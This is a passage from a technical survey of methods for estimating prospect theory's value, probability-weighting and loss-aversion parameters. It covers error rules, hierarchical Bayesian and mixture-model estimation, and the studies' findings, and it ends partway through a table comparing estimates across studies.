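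The method needs certainty equivalents for gambles that vary in both probability and the ratio of the lower outcome to the higher. It works with a few dozen answers per person and runs on standard software, and people only have to compare a gamble with sure amounts. Its main weakness is that the results depend on the formulas chosen. Van de Kuilen and Wakker, whose alternative method is described below, add that utility and weighting can affect choices so similarly that an error in one produces an error in the other.

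Kpegli and colleagues keep a power or exponential value function but estimate the weight of each probability in the experiment separately, without assuming a weighting formula. This takes at least two certainty equivalents per probability, and with a power function the ratio of the lower outcome to the higher must vary, for the reason given above. Using Tversky and Kahneman's data, they confirmed loss aversion but found less probability weighting and rejected the convex value function for losses. The 1992 finding that curvature contributes to risk seeking for losses therefore depends partly on the weighting formula.

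The assumed error term also affects the estimates. If researchers minimize squared errors in dollars, gambles with large prizes dominate the fit. An answer that misses the prediction by 5% of the prize is $20 off for a $400 prize and $2.50 off for a $50 prize, so the larger miss adds 64 times as much to the sum of squares. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) distinguishes errors in certainty equivalents from errors in utilities. The choice between them changes how much each answer counts. With α = 0.5, an error of a given size in utility corresponds to 5.5 times as many dollars near $300 as near $10, while with α = 1 it corresponds to the same number of dollars at both.

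### Binary choices and error rules

Researchers can avoid certainty equivalents by asking people to make many choices between pairs of gambles. Prospect theory, taken literally, predicts that a person always chooses the gamble with the higher value, but people don't always do so. In 1951 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered people a one-in-three chance of winning a varying prize at the risk of losing five cents. One participant always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents, always accepted at 16, and in between accepted more often as the prize rose. *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie* (Stott, 2006) lists eight studies in which people answered the same question twice and changed their choice between 12% and 33% of the time.

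To fit such data, researchers add a rule that turns values into probabilities of choice. The most common is the logit rule:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ[V(A) − V(B)]))

The parameter θ measures how consistently a person chooses the option with the higher value. When θ is large, the person almost always chooses that option, and at θ = 0 the person is equally likely to choose either one. For someone with the 1992 medians, an even chance of $100 has a value of 24.2 and a sure $40 has a value of 25.7. With θ = 0.5, the person would take the gamble 32% of the time.

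For any set of parameters, the rule gives the probability of each choice the person made. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, and maximum likelihood estimation searches for the parameters that maximize it. A model with no predictive power gives each choice a probability of 0.5. In Stott's experiment, for the median model and person, the observed choices had an average probability of 0.66. The practical ceiling is about 0.75, because people change their answers about a quarter of the time.

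This method needs more answers than least squares, because each choice shows only which side of a dividing line a person is on. It also needs questions that people with different parameters would answer differently. Balcombe and Fraser calculate that up to 40% of the gamble pairs in Harrison and Swarthout's experiment were redundant for estimating the parameters. But the method works with almost any set of choices, treats inconsistency as part of the data, and doesn't require people to judge when two options are equally good.

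Its weak point is the error rule. Suppose that all the amounts in the example are ten times larger, so that the person chooses between an even chance of $1,000 and a sure $400. The gamble's certainty equivalent is still the same fraction of the prize. But the difference between the two values is now 7.6 times as large, and the logit rule predicts that the person will take the gamble only 0.4% of the time. A rule due to the psychologist Duncan Luce uses the ratio of the values instead of their difference:

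P(A chosen over B) = V(A)^θ / (V(A)^θ + V(B)^θ)

It predicts the same probability at both stakes. If people are about as inconsistent over large sums as over small ones, a logit model can match this only by lowering α, so that values grow more slowly with the stakes. The estimate of curvature would then partly reflect the pattern of errors.

α and θ are also hard to separate in practice. Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014), in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, found a correlation of −0.92 between their group-level estimates. A lower α shrinks all values, and a higher θ can compensate. Errors may also differ by type of gamble. Balcombe and Fraser estimated separate noise parameters for gains, losses and mixed gambles, and found choices between gains the most predictable. Such differences matter for λ, which depends entirely on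 mixed gambles.

### Stott's 256 versions of the theory

Stott tested value functions, weighting functions and error rules together because they only make predictions in combination. He combined eight value functions, eight weighting functions and four error rules into 256 models, and fitted each model by maximum likelihood to the choices of each of 96 people at the University of Warwick. Each person had made 90 choices between two gambles with outcomes from £0 to £40,000. Stott ranked the models for each person by a standard criterion that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters. The model with a power value function, Prelec's one-parameter weighting function and the logit rule had the best average rank, 48.9 out of 256.

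The best formula for one part of the theory depended on the formulas used for the other parts. The table gives the average rank of four weighting functions, first in combination with all the other functions and then only with those that performed better than average. A lower rank is better.

| Weighting function | Average rank, all partners | Average rank, good partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Prelec, two parameters | 106.2 | 75.5 |
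| Linear in log odds | 114.4 | 79.3 |
| 1992 form | 120.4 | 74.8 |
| Prelec, one parameter | 122.5 | 66.0 |

Across all the value functions and error rules tested, Prelec's two-parameter weighting function did best of the four and his one-parameter function did worst. The order of these two reversed when they were paired only with value functions and error rules that performed well. Stott suggests that the extra parameter compensates for a poor value function, such as a linear or quadratic one, in which case it no longer measures only how people treat probability. The error rule also interacted with the other functions, and most interactions remained statistically significant after Stott removed the weaker functions. He concludes that no theory of risky choice is complete without an explicit account of random error.

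The ranking of the models is less secure than the interactions. By Stott's test, six of the other 255 models were statistically indistinguishable from the best. The probabilities ranged only from 10% to 90%, where the weighting functions look most alike. The criterion measures flexibility by counting parameters, but *Theory as data compression* shows that models with the same number of parameters can allow very different ranges of choices. Stott used only gains, so the results have no bearing on λ.

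Stott's estimates also illustrate the identification problem. With the linear-in-log-odds function, the median α was 0.19, the median s was 0.96 and the median δ was 1.40. These values describe people who treat probabilities almost linearly, are optimistic, and have an extremely curved value function, somewhat like the person in the bottom row of the first table. Richard Gonzalez and George Wu also noticed, in a 1999 study, that higher elevation and a lower exponent explain choices about as well as the reverse. Stott chose his questions to reduce this trade-off. He suggests that the unusual questions, the large amounts and the payment (a maximum of £5 for a nominal £40,000) may explain why his results differ from earlier ones. The logit rule, applied to stakes that varied sixteenfold, may be another reason.

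### Where the 1992 weighting function stops rising

The failure of the 1992 weighting function to rise throughout when γ is very low matters when a computer searches for the best γ. Differentiating the formula shows that the function rises at p only if

γ + t > (1 − γ)t^γ

where t = p/(1 − p) is the odds of winning. For γ = 0.61 this holds at every probability. As γ falls, the condition first fails at γ ≈ 0.279, at a probability of about 10%. This agrees with the threshold that Fehr-Duda and Epper give. Bleichrodt and Pinto (2000), in *A Parameter-Free Elicitation of the Probability Weighting Function in Medical Decision Analysis*, put it at 0.27, which is slightly too low.

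When γ is below the threshold, the weighting curve rises, falls and then rises again. At γ = 0.25 it falls between probabilities of about 1.5% and 24%, so a 2% chance has a weight of 0.106 and a 20% chance has a weight of 0.098. With α = 0.88, a person with this function would pay $7.84 for a 2% chance of $100 and only $7.18 for a 20% chance.

The 1992 medians are well above this range, but an estimate for a very insensitive or inconsistent person may not be. Researchers can prevent the problem by setting a lower limit on γ, though an estimate at that limit suggests that the formula does not suit the person. The linear-in-log-odds and Prelec functions increase with probability for all positive values of their parameters.

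### Measuring value before weighting

Another approach is to design the questions so that the weighting function cancels out. Wakker and Deneffe published this method, the trade-off method, in 1996. Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2009), in *The Midweight Method to Measure Attitudes towards Risk and Ambiguity*, used it as follows. The participant first compares two gambles:

- a 25% chance of €60, and otherwise €40
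- a 25% chance of x₁, and otherwise €30

The experimenter varies x₁ until the participant finds them equally good. The next question replaces the €60 with the participant's own x₁, and x₁ with a new amount x₂. If w is the weight of the 25% chance, the two answers imply

w[v(x₁) − v(60)] = (1 − w)[v(40) − v(30)]

w[v(x₂) − v(x₁)] = (1 − w)[v(40) − v(30)]

The right-hand sides are identical, so v(x₂) − v(x₁) = v(x₁) − v(60), whatever w is. This means €60, x₁ and x₂ are equally spaced in value. By asking further questions, researchers can extend the sequence and trace out the value function without assuming a formula for it.

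The second step uses these amounts to measure probability weights. In *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, Abdellaoui (2000) looked for the probability p that makes a person indifferent between receiving a middle amount of the sequence for sure and a gamble that pays the highest amount with probability p and the lowest otherwise. If the sequence has six steps of equal value and the sure amount is three steps up, then w(p) = 3/6. He found a concave value function for gains.

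Bleichrodt and Pinto were concerned that people may pay more attention to whichever quantity they have to adjust, so they varied outcomes in both steps. Their 51 students chose between medical treatments with different remaining years of life. The first step gave amounts x₁ to x₆, and the second asked for a number of years z that made two treatments equally good:

- a chance p of x₄ years, and otherwise x₃
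- a chance p of x₅ years, and otherwise z

The weight follows from the utilities:

w(p) = [u(x₃) − u(z)] / ([u(x₃) − u(z)] + [u(x₅) − u(x₄)])

If z is half a step below x₃, for example, the weight is 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third. Since z usually falls between two amounts in the sequence, researchers have to interpolate its utility. Bleichrodt and Pinto found that the median weight of an even chance was 0.53 when they joined the points with straight lines and 0.46 when they fitted a power function. So even a method that makes almost no assumptions left it unclear whether people overweight or underweight an even chance.

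A wrong formula for w cannot distort the method's estimate of v. However, the method needs a special experiment because each question depends on the previous answer. Richard (2022) notes in *The nature of heterogeneity in risk attitudes* that researchers cannot apply it to most existing data. Participants must also compare two risky gambles, which is harder than comparing a gamble with a sure amount. Kpegli and colleagues add that if the experimenter pays out one of the gambles at random, a participant has a reason to exaggerate x₁, because a larger x₁ improves the gamble in the next question.

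Errors also carry over from one chained question to the next. Someone with the 1992 parameters for gains would answer about €87 for x₁ and €114 for x₂, giving steps of €26.60 and €27.70. The small increase between the steps is the evidence of curvature. If the person overstated x₁ by €5 and made no other mistake, the next answer would be about €119.50. The steps would then be €31.60 and €27.90, and the value function would look convex instead of concave. Van de Kuilen and Wakker located each answer within a €3 interval. They measured x₁ and x₂ twice and took averages because the rest of the experiment depended on those two values.

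Bleichrodt and Pinto simulated random errors with a standard deviation of 5% and found that the resulting errors in the weights never exceeded 4.8% of the weight. They concluded that error propagation was not a problem. But these figures are for weights averaged over the whole group, in which independent errors largely cancel out. The errors for one person would be several times larger.

Van de Kuilen and Wakker's midweight method shortens the chain to three amounts equally spaced in value. The participant chooses between the middle amount for sure and a gamble that gives the highest amount with probability g and the lowest otherwise. Relative to the sure amount, the gamble is one step up in value with weight w(g) and one step down with weight 1 − w(g), so a participant who is indifferent has w(g) = 0.5. With the 1992 weighting function, g would be about 65%. The same method then finds the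 probability whose weight is halfway between 0 and 0.5, and so on.

A similar cancellation works for losses. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, use a method by Abdellaoui and co-workers that separates loss aversion from curvature and probability weighting. The method is built on three answers. With the 1992 medians, a person would accept an even chance of winning $100 if the possible loss were no more than $36.50. They would value the 50% chance of winning $100 at $37.40, and the 50% chance of losing $36.50 at −$14.90. At a loss of $36.50, the two halves of the mixed gamble exactly offset each other, so a sure gain of $37.40 must be as good as a sure loss of $14.90 is bad. This comparison involves no probabilities, so only the curvature of v is needed to convert the ratio of the two amounts, 2.51, into the λ of 2.25.

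### Hierarchical Bayesian estimation

When researchers fit each person separately, they use only that person's answers, and if those are noisy the estimates can be extreme. They can instead fit one set of parameters to everybody, which treats all participants as identical. Hierarchical estimation is a compromise that assumes each person's parameters come from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution and the individual parameters together. In the Bayesian version, the researcher starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different parameter values are before seeing the data, and updates it using the observed choices.

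The result is that uncertain individual estimates move towards the group average. In the simplest case, with normal distributions, the combined estimate is

m + [S²/(S² + e²)] × (own estimate − m)

where m is the group average, S is the standard deviation of the true values across people, and e is the standard error of the person's own estimate. Suppose that exponents average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that one person's choices on their own give an estimate of 1.4. If the standard error is 0.4, the combined estimate is 0.92. If it is only 0.1, the estimate remains at 1.28.

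Hierarchical Bayesian estimation can work with fewer choices per person than separate estimation, provided there are enough people to estimate the group distribution. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*, argue for it over the usual practice of fitting each person separately by maximum likelihood. In a simulation, it recovered the true parameters somewhat more accurately. But the simulated people all had the same parameters, and the method helps most in that case because it moves each person's estimates towards the group average.

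Scheibehenne and Pachur tested hierarchical estimation on data from 64 people who made 138 choices in each of two sessions a week apart. Relative to their average size, hierarchical estimates of the prospect-theory parameters differed less between sessions than separate estimates did. However, they did not correlate better across sessions, and for θ the correlation was lower. The two methods predicted choices in the second session about equally well. When Scheibehenne and Pachur fitted a rival theory of risky choice to the same data, the correlation for θ fell from 0.74 with separate estimates to 0.29 with hierarchical ones. A few people had high values in both sessions, a stable difference that hierarchical estimation largely removed. They suspect that parameters that are hard to tell apart, such as α and θ, are the most vulnerable to this.

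Hierarchical estimation cannot make up for a wrong formula either. Balcombe and Fraser applied it to 143 students who each made 100 choices between a gamble and a sure amount, 53 of which involved mixed gambles. They centred the prior for every parameter on 1, the value for someone who maximizes expected value. Their simplest model gave a loss exponent above 1, contrary to prospect theory. The exponent fell to 1 or below when they let the value function take a different shape near zero and allowed for a preference for or against sure amounts.

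The choice of method also affects how much people seem to differ. In the example above, the true exponents have a standard deviation of 0.2, and each person's separate estimate has a standard error of 0.4. The separate estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.45, because they include the noise, and the hierarchical estimates would have one of about 0.09.

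## How much do the parameters differ from one person to another?

Estimates for individuals vary widely, partly because of error. Richard Gonzalez and George Wu reduced this error in their 1999 study by collecting far more answers from each person than Tversky and Kahneman had in 1992.

### Ten people and 165 gambles

The participants were ten psychology graduate students. Each gave a certainty equivalent for 165 gambles with gains, formed by combining 15 pairs of outcomes with 11 probabilities between 1% and 99%. The payment scheme was incentive compatible, meaning that nobody could expect to gain by misreporting a preference. Eight of the 15 pairs offered either a prize of $25 to $800 or nothing. The other seven had a guaranteed minimum, which was needed to separate curvature from probability weighting.

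Gonzalez and Wu first estimated v and w without assuming a formula for either. They treated the value of each of the eight prizes and the weight of each of the 11 probabilities as a separate unknown. Since v has no natural unit, one of the eight values is arbitrary, which leaves 18 unknowns to estimate from each person's 165 answers. Estimating them all at once is awkward because the value of a two-outcome gamble multiplies unknown weights by unknown values. But if the weights are known, the gamble's value is linear in the values of its outcomes, and if those values are known, it is linear in the weights. The alternating least-squares algorithm therefore starts from a guess at the weights and finds the values that best fit the person's answers by least squares. It then holds those values fixed, finds the best weights, and repeats both steps until neither set changes appreciably. A certainty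 equivalent usually falls between two of the prizes, so its value has to be interpolated.

Some of the resulting weighting curves were almost flat between small and large probabilities while others rose steadily, and some lay much higher than others. Gonzalez and Wu attribute the difference in steepness to how well a person discriminates between probabilities, and the difference in height to how attractive the person finds gambling. They regard these as separate psychological properties, so they chose the linear-in-log-odds function, which has a parameter for each, and combined it with a power value function. The table gives their estimates. The lowest figures across the rows do not all come from one person, and neither do the highest.

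| | α | s | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median data | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Lowest of the ten people | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Highest of the ten people | 0.68 | 0.89 | 1.51 |

People differ widely in s. With δ at 0.77, raising the chance of winning from 5% to 95% adds 0.86 to the weight for someone with s = 0.89, but only 0.21 for someone with s = 0.15. People also differ widely in δ. The weight of a 50% chance is 0.17 at the lowest δ and 0.60 at the highest.

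Gonzalez and Wu also tested the one-parameter weighting function of 1992. They rejected it for six of the ten people but not for the median data. Part of the reason is that the function cannot give an even chance a weight above one half, so it cannot fit anyone with an elevation above 1. It can give an even chance a weight of 0.17 only if γ⁺ is about 0.31, close to the value below which the function no longer rises everywhere. In the median data, the optimists and the pessimists probably offset each other. A function that fits a group's median may therefore be wrong for most of its members.

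### Which of these differences are firm?

The estimates of elevation (δ) and α were correlated at −0.98, which again reflects the trade-off between curvature and weighting. With the parameters of the median data, an even chance of $100 is worth about $18, half the 1992 figure. Someone with α = 0.68 and δ = 0.46, or with α = 0.23 and δ = 2.09, would give the same value. The seven pairs with a guaranteed minimum distinguish these people only slightly. For an even chance of $50 or $100, the median parameters predict $70, and α = 0.68 with δ = 0.46 predicts $65.

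So we should not read much into the difference between one person's α of 0.3 and another's of 0.6 unless we also know their elevations. Together, a person's α and elevation give a good estimate of how cautious that person is about a given gamble, but they don't reliably show how much of the caution comes from curvature and how much from pessimism.

Sensitivity can be estimated much more reliably. With Prelec's function and one-prize gambles, α and δ affect the prediction only through their ratio, while s enters separately. An insensitive person's certainty equivalents barely change with probability, and altering α or δ cannot reproduce that pattern at both low and high probabilities. The trade-off between α and δ therefore does not affect the conclusion that some of the ten people discriminated between probabilities far better than others. But a sample of ten graduate students at one university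 is not enough to show how common each pattern is.

### How a finite mixture model sorts people into types

A finite mixture model lies between fitting separate parameters for each person, as Gonzalez and Wu did, and fitting one set to everybody. It assumes that the population contains a small number of types, that people of the same type share the same parameters, and that nobody knows in advance who belongs to which type. Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2010), in *Risk and Rationality*, applied such a model to certainty equivalents from two Swiss experiments and one Chinese experiment.

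For each type, the formulas for v and w give a certainty equivalent for every gamble. A person's actual answer differs from this by a random error, assumed to be normally distributed. *Rationality on the rise* (Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues, 2010) describes a version in which the standard deviation of the error is proportional to the gap between the gamble's two outcomes, because the sure amounts on the choice list are spread over that gap. Each person has one error parameter for gains and another for losses. A large error parameter can therefore account for a careless person's scattered answers without unusual preferences.

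Suppose that there are two types, A and B, with shares π_A and π_B. Multiplying the probability densities of all of a person's answers under type A's parameters gives f_A, a measure of how well type A explains that person. Type B gives f_B in the same way. Since the person's type is unknown, their contribution to the likelihood is the weighted sum

π_A f_A + π_B f_B

The researcher looks for the shares, the type parameters and the individual error parameters that make the product of these sums as large as possible. Once they are found, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the person is of type A:

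τ = π_A f_A / (π_A f_A + π_B f_B)

A few answers can show which type a person probably belongs to. In the Beijing results below, one type is close to expected value and another distorts probabilities strongly. For a 5% chance of 20 yuan and otherwise 7 yuan, the first type's certainty equivalent is 7.9 yuan and the second's is 11.2. For a 95% chance of 20 yuan, they are 19.0 and 15.4. Suppose a person answers 10.5 and 16, and the error in each answer has a standard deviation of 2 yuan. If 27% of people are of the first type, the probability that this person is one of them falls to 14% after the first answer and 5% after the second. Ten answers that each favoured the same type by two to one would turn even odds into 1,024 to 1.

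Finding the best parameters is harder than this, since the types depend on who belongs to them, and who belongs to them depends on what the types are like. The *Supplement to "Risk and Rationality"* (2010), by the same three economists, describes how they deal with the circularity. They use the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps:

1. Given the current parameters and shares, calculate each person's probability of belonging to each type.
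2. Set each share to the average of those probabilities, and re-estimate each type's parameters from everyone's answers, counting each person in proportion to their probability of belonging to it.

The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, so the algorithm climbs until it reaches a peak, which may be only a local one. For one of the Swiss samples, Bruhin and colleagues had to use a randomized version that occasionally restarts from a different point. They switched to a faster method near the end, and they report that the estimates did not depend on the starting values.

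### The types in Zurich and Beijing

Bruhin and colleagues found two types of people in all three samples. Roughly 80% distorted probabilities as prospect theory describes, though to varying degrees. The other 20% or so weighted probabilities nearly linearly and came close to maximizing expected value. The model assigned almost everyone to one type with a probability near 1.

Both types follow the same flexible formulas, and the model doesn't require either to obey expected utility theory. Finding a group close to expected value is therefore more informative than it would be if the researchers had built such a group in. But the parameters of the combined samples don't reveal this group. The table shows the estimates that Bruhin and colleagues obtained with a single type for everybody.

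| Sample | People | Answers per person | α | s, gains | δ, gains | β | s, losses | δ, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich 2003 | 179 | 50 | 1.04 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 1.08 | 0.49 | 1.03 |
| Zurich 2006 | 118 | 40 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 1.09 | 0.58 | 1.04 |
| Beijing 2005 | 151 | 28 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 1.30 | 1.13 | 0.38 | 0.94 |

The table has no λ because none of the gambles mixed gains and losses. The loss exponents are all above 1, which implies a slightly concave value function for losses, whereas the 1992 medians imply a convex one.

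The Beijing students look very different from the Zurich ones, with a far more curved value function for gains and a far more optimistic weighting function. But their low α comes with a high δ, as the trade-off would lead us to expect. For an even chance of 20 yuan or 7 yuan, one of the Beijing gambles, the Beijing parameters predict a certainty equivalent of 13.4 yuan and the Zurich 2003 parameters predict 13.1. The predictions differ seriously only for gambles that can pay nothing, and the Beijing study included no such gambles. An even chance of 20 yuan or nothing would be worth 5.5 yuan with the Beijing parameters and 9.6 with the Zurich ones. The Beijing α is also estimated less precisely, with a standard error of 0.116 against 0.021 in Zurich.

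Fehr-Duda and colleagues give the fullest account of the two types, from 153 students in what appears to be the same Beijing experiment. The students valued 28 gambles with small outcomes and 28 with outcomes up to 950 yuan, more than most of them had to spend in a month. Half of the gambles offered gains and half offered losses, and the experimenters gave the students money to cover the losses. Payment depended on one small-stake and one high-stake decision, drawn at random. Bruhin and colleagues appear to have used only the small-stake half, since their sample has 28 answers per person and their estimates are nearly identical to those of Fehr-Duda and colleagues. The next table gives the small-stake parameters for the two types.

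| Type | Share | α | s, gains | δ, gains | β | s, losses | δ, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near expected value | 27% | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.16 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Distorts probabilities | 73% | 0.43 | 0.23 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 0.28 | 0.92 |

The smaller group's exponents are statistically indistinguishable from 1. Its sensitivity is somewhat below 1, but its median certainty equivalents were close to expected value at both levels of stakes. The larger group is extremely insensitive to changes in probability. In the example above, raising the chance of the larger prize from 5% to 95% adds 11.1 yuan to the smaller group's certainty equivalent and only 4.2 yuan to the larger group's. A model that assumes everyone is the same type gives s = 0.32, which describes neither group.

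Higher stakes made the larger group markedly less optimistic about gains, with δ falling from 1.27 to 0.92, but did not significantly change the smaller group's parameters. The increase in risk aversion therefore came from about three quarters of the participants, although it looks like a general human tendency in the combined data.

### Are there really types?

The clean assignment of people to types shows which type each person resembles more, but not that the people within a type are alike. The model assumes that they are alike and counts any remaining differences as error. As the example with the two answers shows, the probabilities of belonging to each type move quickly towards 0 or 1 when each person answers dozens of questions. This would happen even if sensitivity varied smoothly across the population, except for people about halfway between the two type averages.

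The number of types is also uncertain. Fehr-Duda and colleagues compared models with one, two and three types. The three-type model scored best on two standard criteria of the kind that Stott used. The two-type model scored best on a criterion that measures how ambiguously a model assigns people to types, although the ambiguity was tiny in both cases. They settled on two types because adding a third only split the larger group into two subgroups with qualitatively similar parameters, while the smaller group kept its size and members.

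Bruhin and colleagues report three-type models for the three samples combined, with separate estimates for the 246 men and 202 women.

| Group | Share | α | s, gains | δ, gains | β | s, losses | δ, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, near expected value | 18% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 1.08 |
| Men, distorting I | 33% | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| Men, distorting II | 49% | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.07 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
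| Women, near expected value | 24% | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 1.16 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Women, distorting I | 37% | 0.97 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Women, distorting II | 39% | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 1.30 | 0.31 | 1.26 |

Weighted by the numbers of men and women, the share of people near expected value is 21%, which agrees with the two-type result. Among men, the two groups that distort probabilities differ mainly in sensitivity. Among women, they are about equally insensitive, but group I is more optimistic than group II about both gains and losses. (For losses, a high δ means pessimism.) The standard errors are about 0.1 for the men's sensitivities and between 0.2 and 0.3 for the women's elevations, so the differences between the two groups are only suggestive. If the groups were real kinds of people, we would expect roughly the same two kinds among men and women. It seems more likely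 that people who distort probabilities vary by degrees in both sensitivity and elevation, and that the model splits this variation wherever the split best fits the data.

The division between the 20% and the rest is better supported. It appeared in three samples from two countries, and it holds across gains and losses. Someone who treats probabilities almost linearly when winning money tends to do so when losing it, and when Fehr-Duda and colleagues classified people separately for gains and losses, the model fitted worse than when each person had a single type throughout. In every group α lies between 0.91 and 0.99, so these people differ mostly in how they treat probabilities.

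### Why other studies find different shares

Several other mixture studies also find that some people, or some choices, fit expected utility theory and others do not, but they disagree about the proportions. Fehr-Duda and colleagues report that Anna Conte, John Hey and Peter Moffatt (2011) found a split similar to their own, about 80% to 20%, in British data on gains, although Conte and colleagues used choices between pairs of gambles instead of certainty equivalents and allowed parameters to vary continuously within each type. In *Expected Utility Theory and Prospect Theory*, Harrison and Rutström (2009) found that each theory accounted for roughly half of the choices. Luís Santos-Pinto and colleagues asked people to accept or reject mixed gambles, classed about half of them as expected-utility maximizers and found no loss aversion in the rest.

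One reason for the disagreement is that these studies do not all measure the same thing. Bruhin and colleagues estimate the proportion of people who belong to each type, whereas Harrison and Rutström estimate the fraction of choices that each theory describes, so one person's choices can be divided between the theories. The two numbers can differ even in the same population. Suppose that 20% of people follow expected utility and 80% follow prospect theory, and that everybody follows their own theory's prediction in 75% of their choices. Among choices where the theories disagree, the share in line with expected utility is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 35%. A mixture model tries to correct for such errors, but the accuracy of the correction depends on the model's assumptions about them.

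The estimated shares also depend on how the groups are defined. The smaller group in Zurich and Beijing comes close to maximizing expected *value*. In the models of Harrison and Rutström and of Conte and co-workers, the expected-utility group can have a curved utility function, so it can include clearly risk-averse people. Such people are hard to distinguish from mild distorters of probability unless the gambles include very small or very large probabilities. The expected-utility maximizer with α = 0.70 from the earlier example matches a person with the 1992 medians in valuing an even chance of $100, and their valuations differ only at probabilities like 5%. In an experiment with mostly moderate probabilities, both theories will therefore describe many people about equally well, and the estimated shares will depend heavily on the formulas and the error rule.

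The choice of candidate theories has a similar effect. A model with two theories must divide everyone between them, including people whom neither describes. Harrison and Swarthout compared prospect theory with expected utility theory and three other models, and the share of any one theory usually falls as more are included. It would be unwise to quote 80% or 50% as the proportion of people who behave according to prospect theory without saying how the study counted them and which alternatives it considered.

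### How much of the variety is noise?

A more basic objection to every study that reports individual parameters is that noisy answers make people's estimates differ even if their preferences are identical. Richard calls this spurious heterogeneity and argues that researchers have overstated how much people differ. In his data, 139 students and employees at a university in Moldova each made 70 choices between gambles for large stakes. Those whose choices counted for payment received, on average, more than half the average weekly salary. Five of the questions came up twice, and participants gave the same answer only about 70% of the time. A model fitted to one person's 70 choices will therefore partly describe that person's mistakes.

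Moving individual estimates towards the group average tests whether the extreme ones are accurate, because if they were, moving them would make predictions worse. Richard cites several studies in which doing so improved predictions or made estimates more stable, including the work of Nilsson and colleagues and a study by Ryan Murphy and Robert ten Brincke, who obtained similar gains without Bayesian statistics. However, Scheibehenne and Pachur found that hierarchical and separate estimates predicted choices a week later about equally well.

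We can roughly estimate how much noise contributes to the differences among Gonzalez and Wu's ten students. The range of ten draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.1 standard deviations, so sensitivities between 0.15 and 0.89 correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.24. If each estimate had a standard error of 0.15, the true standard deviation would be about 0.19, and noise would explain only part of the differences. If the students were identical, the standard errors would have to be about 0.24 to produce the entire range, which seems large for estimates based on 165 answers each.

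Noise can bias the estimates as well as add scatter, because errors near the end of a choice list can only go in one direction. Suppose a person values gambles at exactly their expected value but picks a random switching point on one gamble in five. The person's average answer will be 14% of the way up the list for a 5% chance of the larger outcome, and 86% of the way up for a 95% chance. With no curvature, those averages imply a sensitivity of 0.62. Differences in carelessness could therefore look like differences in how people perceive probability. Giving each person their own error parameter, as Bruhin and colleagues do, does not solve this problem, because the model still assumes that errors average out to zero.

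But carelessness of this kind is unlikely to explain most of the distortion in Beijing. To reach the majority's sensitivity of 0.23, an expected-value maximizer would have to answer at random on nearly two thirds of the gambles. Carelessness is a more serious worry for moderate differences, such as the gap between the two groups of men, whose sensitivities were 0.26 and 0.51.

To test which of the remaining differences are real, Richard fitted the model to four fifths of the choices and checked how well it predicted the rest. Giving everyone the same utility function did not reduce predictive accuracy, but giving everyone the same weighting function reduced it sharply. He concluded that people in his sample differed in how they treated probabilities, mostly in the elevation of the weighting function, and not in how they valued money.

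His individual estimates, which the hierarchical method had already pulled closer together, show the same imbalance. Converted from logarithms, the middle half of the sample had exponents between 0.25 and 0.38 and sensitivities between 0.34 and 0.95. The elevation parameter of Prelec's function ranged from 0.67 to 1.84. At the median sensitivity, those two elevations give a 50% chance a weight of 0.58 and 0.22 respectively.

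The result is good evidence that differences in weighting are not just noise, because noise in one set of choices cannot help to predict another. It is weaker evidence that everyone has the same curvature, because elevation and α can have similar effects on predicted choices. A model with individual elevations can therefore fit real differences in curvature and still predict well. The comparison also favors individual weighting functions, since a common one removes individual differences in sensitivity as well as in elevation, and no value function can make up for the lost differences in sensitivity.

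Differences that recur across samples are also hard to attribute to noise. Bruhin and colleagues estimated how the parameters varied with gender, income and number of semesters studied. Women had lower sensitivity than men for both gains and losses in all three samples. The six differences ranged from 0.11 to 0.32, and each was significant at the 1% level. Curvature did not differ significantly by gender in any sample. Women were also more pessimistic about gains in both Zurich samples, though not in Beijing. Income and semesters studied had mostly small and inconsistent effects.

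## What values of curvature and probability weighting does the literature as a whole report?

Estimates for a typical person also vary widely across studies. Camerer and Ho (1994), in *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability*, fitted the theory to data from nine studies, and George Wu and Richard Gonzalez (1996) estimated it from the choices of 420 people. Abdellaoui (2000) fitted formulas to the results of his parameter-free method. Booij, van Praag and van de Kuilen (2009), in *A Parametric Analysis of Prospect Theory's Functionals for the General Population*, used a representative Dutch sample, and l'Haridon and Vieider (2019), in *All over the map*, tested students in 30 countries. The table compares these estimates with the 1992 medians and two sets of estimates from the last section. The figures for Camerer and Ho, Wu and Gonzalez, and Abdellaoui come from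 Booij and colleagues' list of earlier estimates.

| Study | People | Task | Paid by choice | α | Weighting, gains | w⁺(0.5) | β | Weighting, losses | w⁻(0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 25 | Choice lists | No | 0.88 | γ⁺ 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.88 | γ⁻ 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Camerer and Ho | 1,497 | Choices | No | 0.22 | γ⁺ 0.56 | 0.39 | – | – | – |
| Wu and Gonzalez | 420 | Choices | No | 0.50 | γ⁺ 0.71 | 0.46 | – | – | – |
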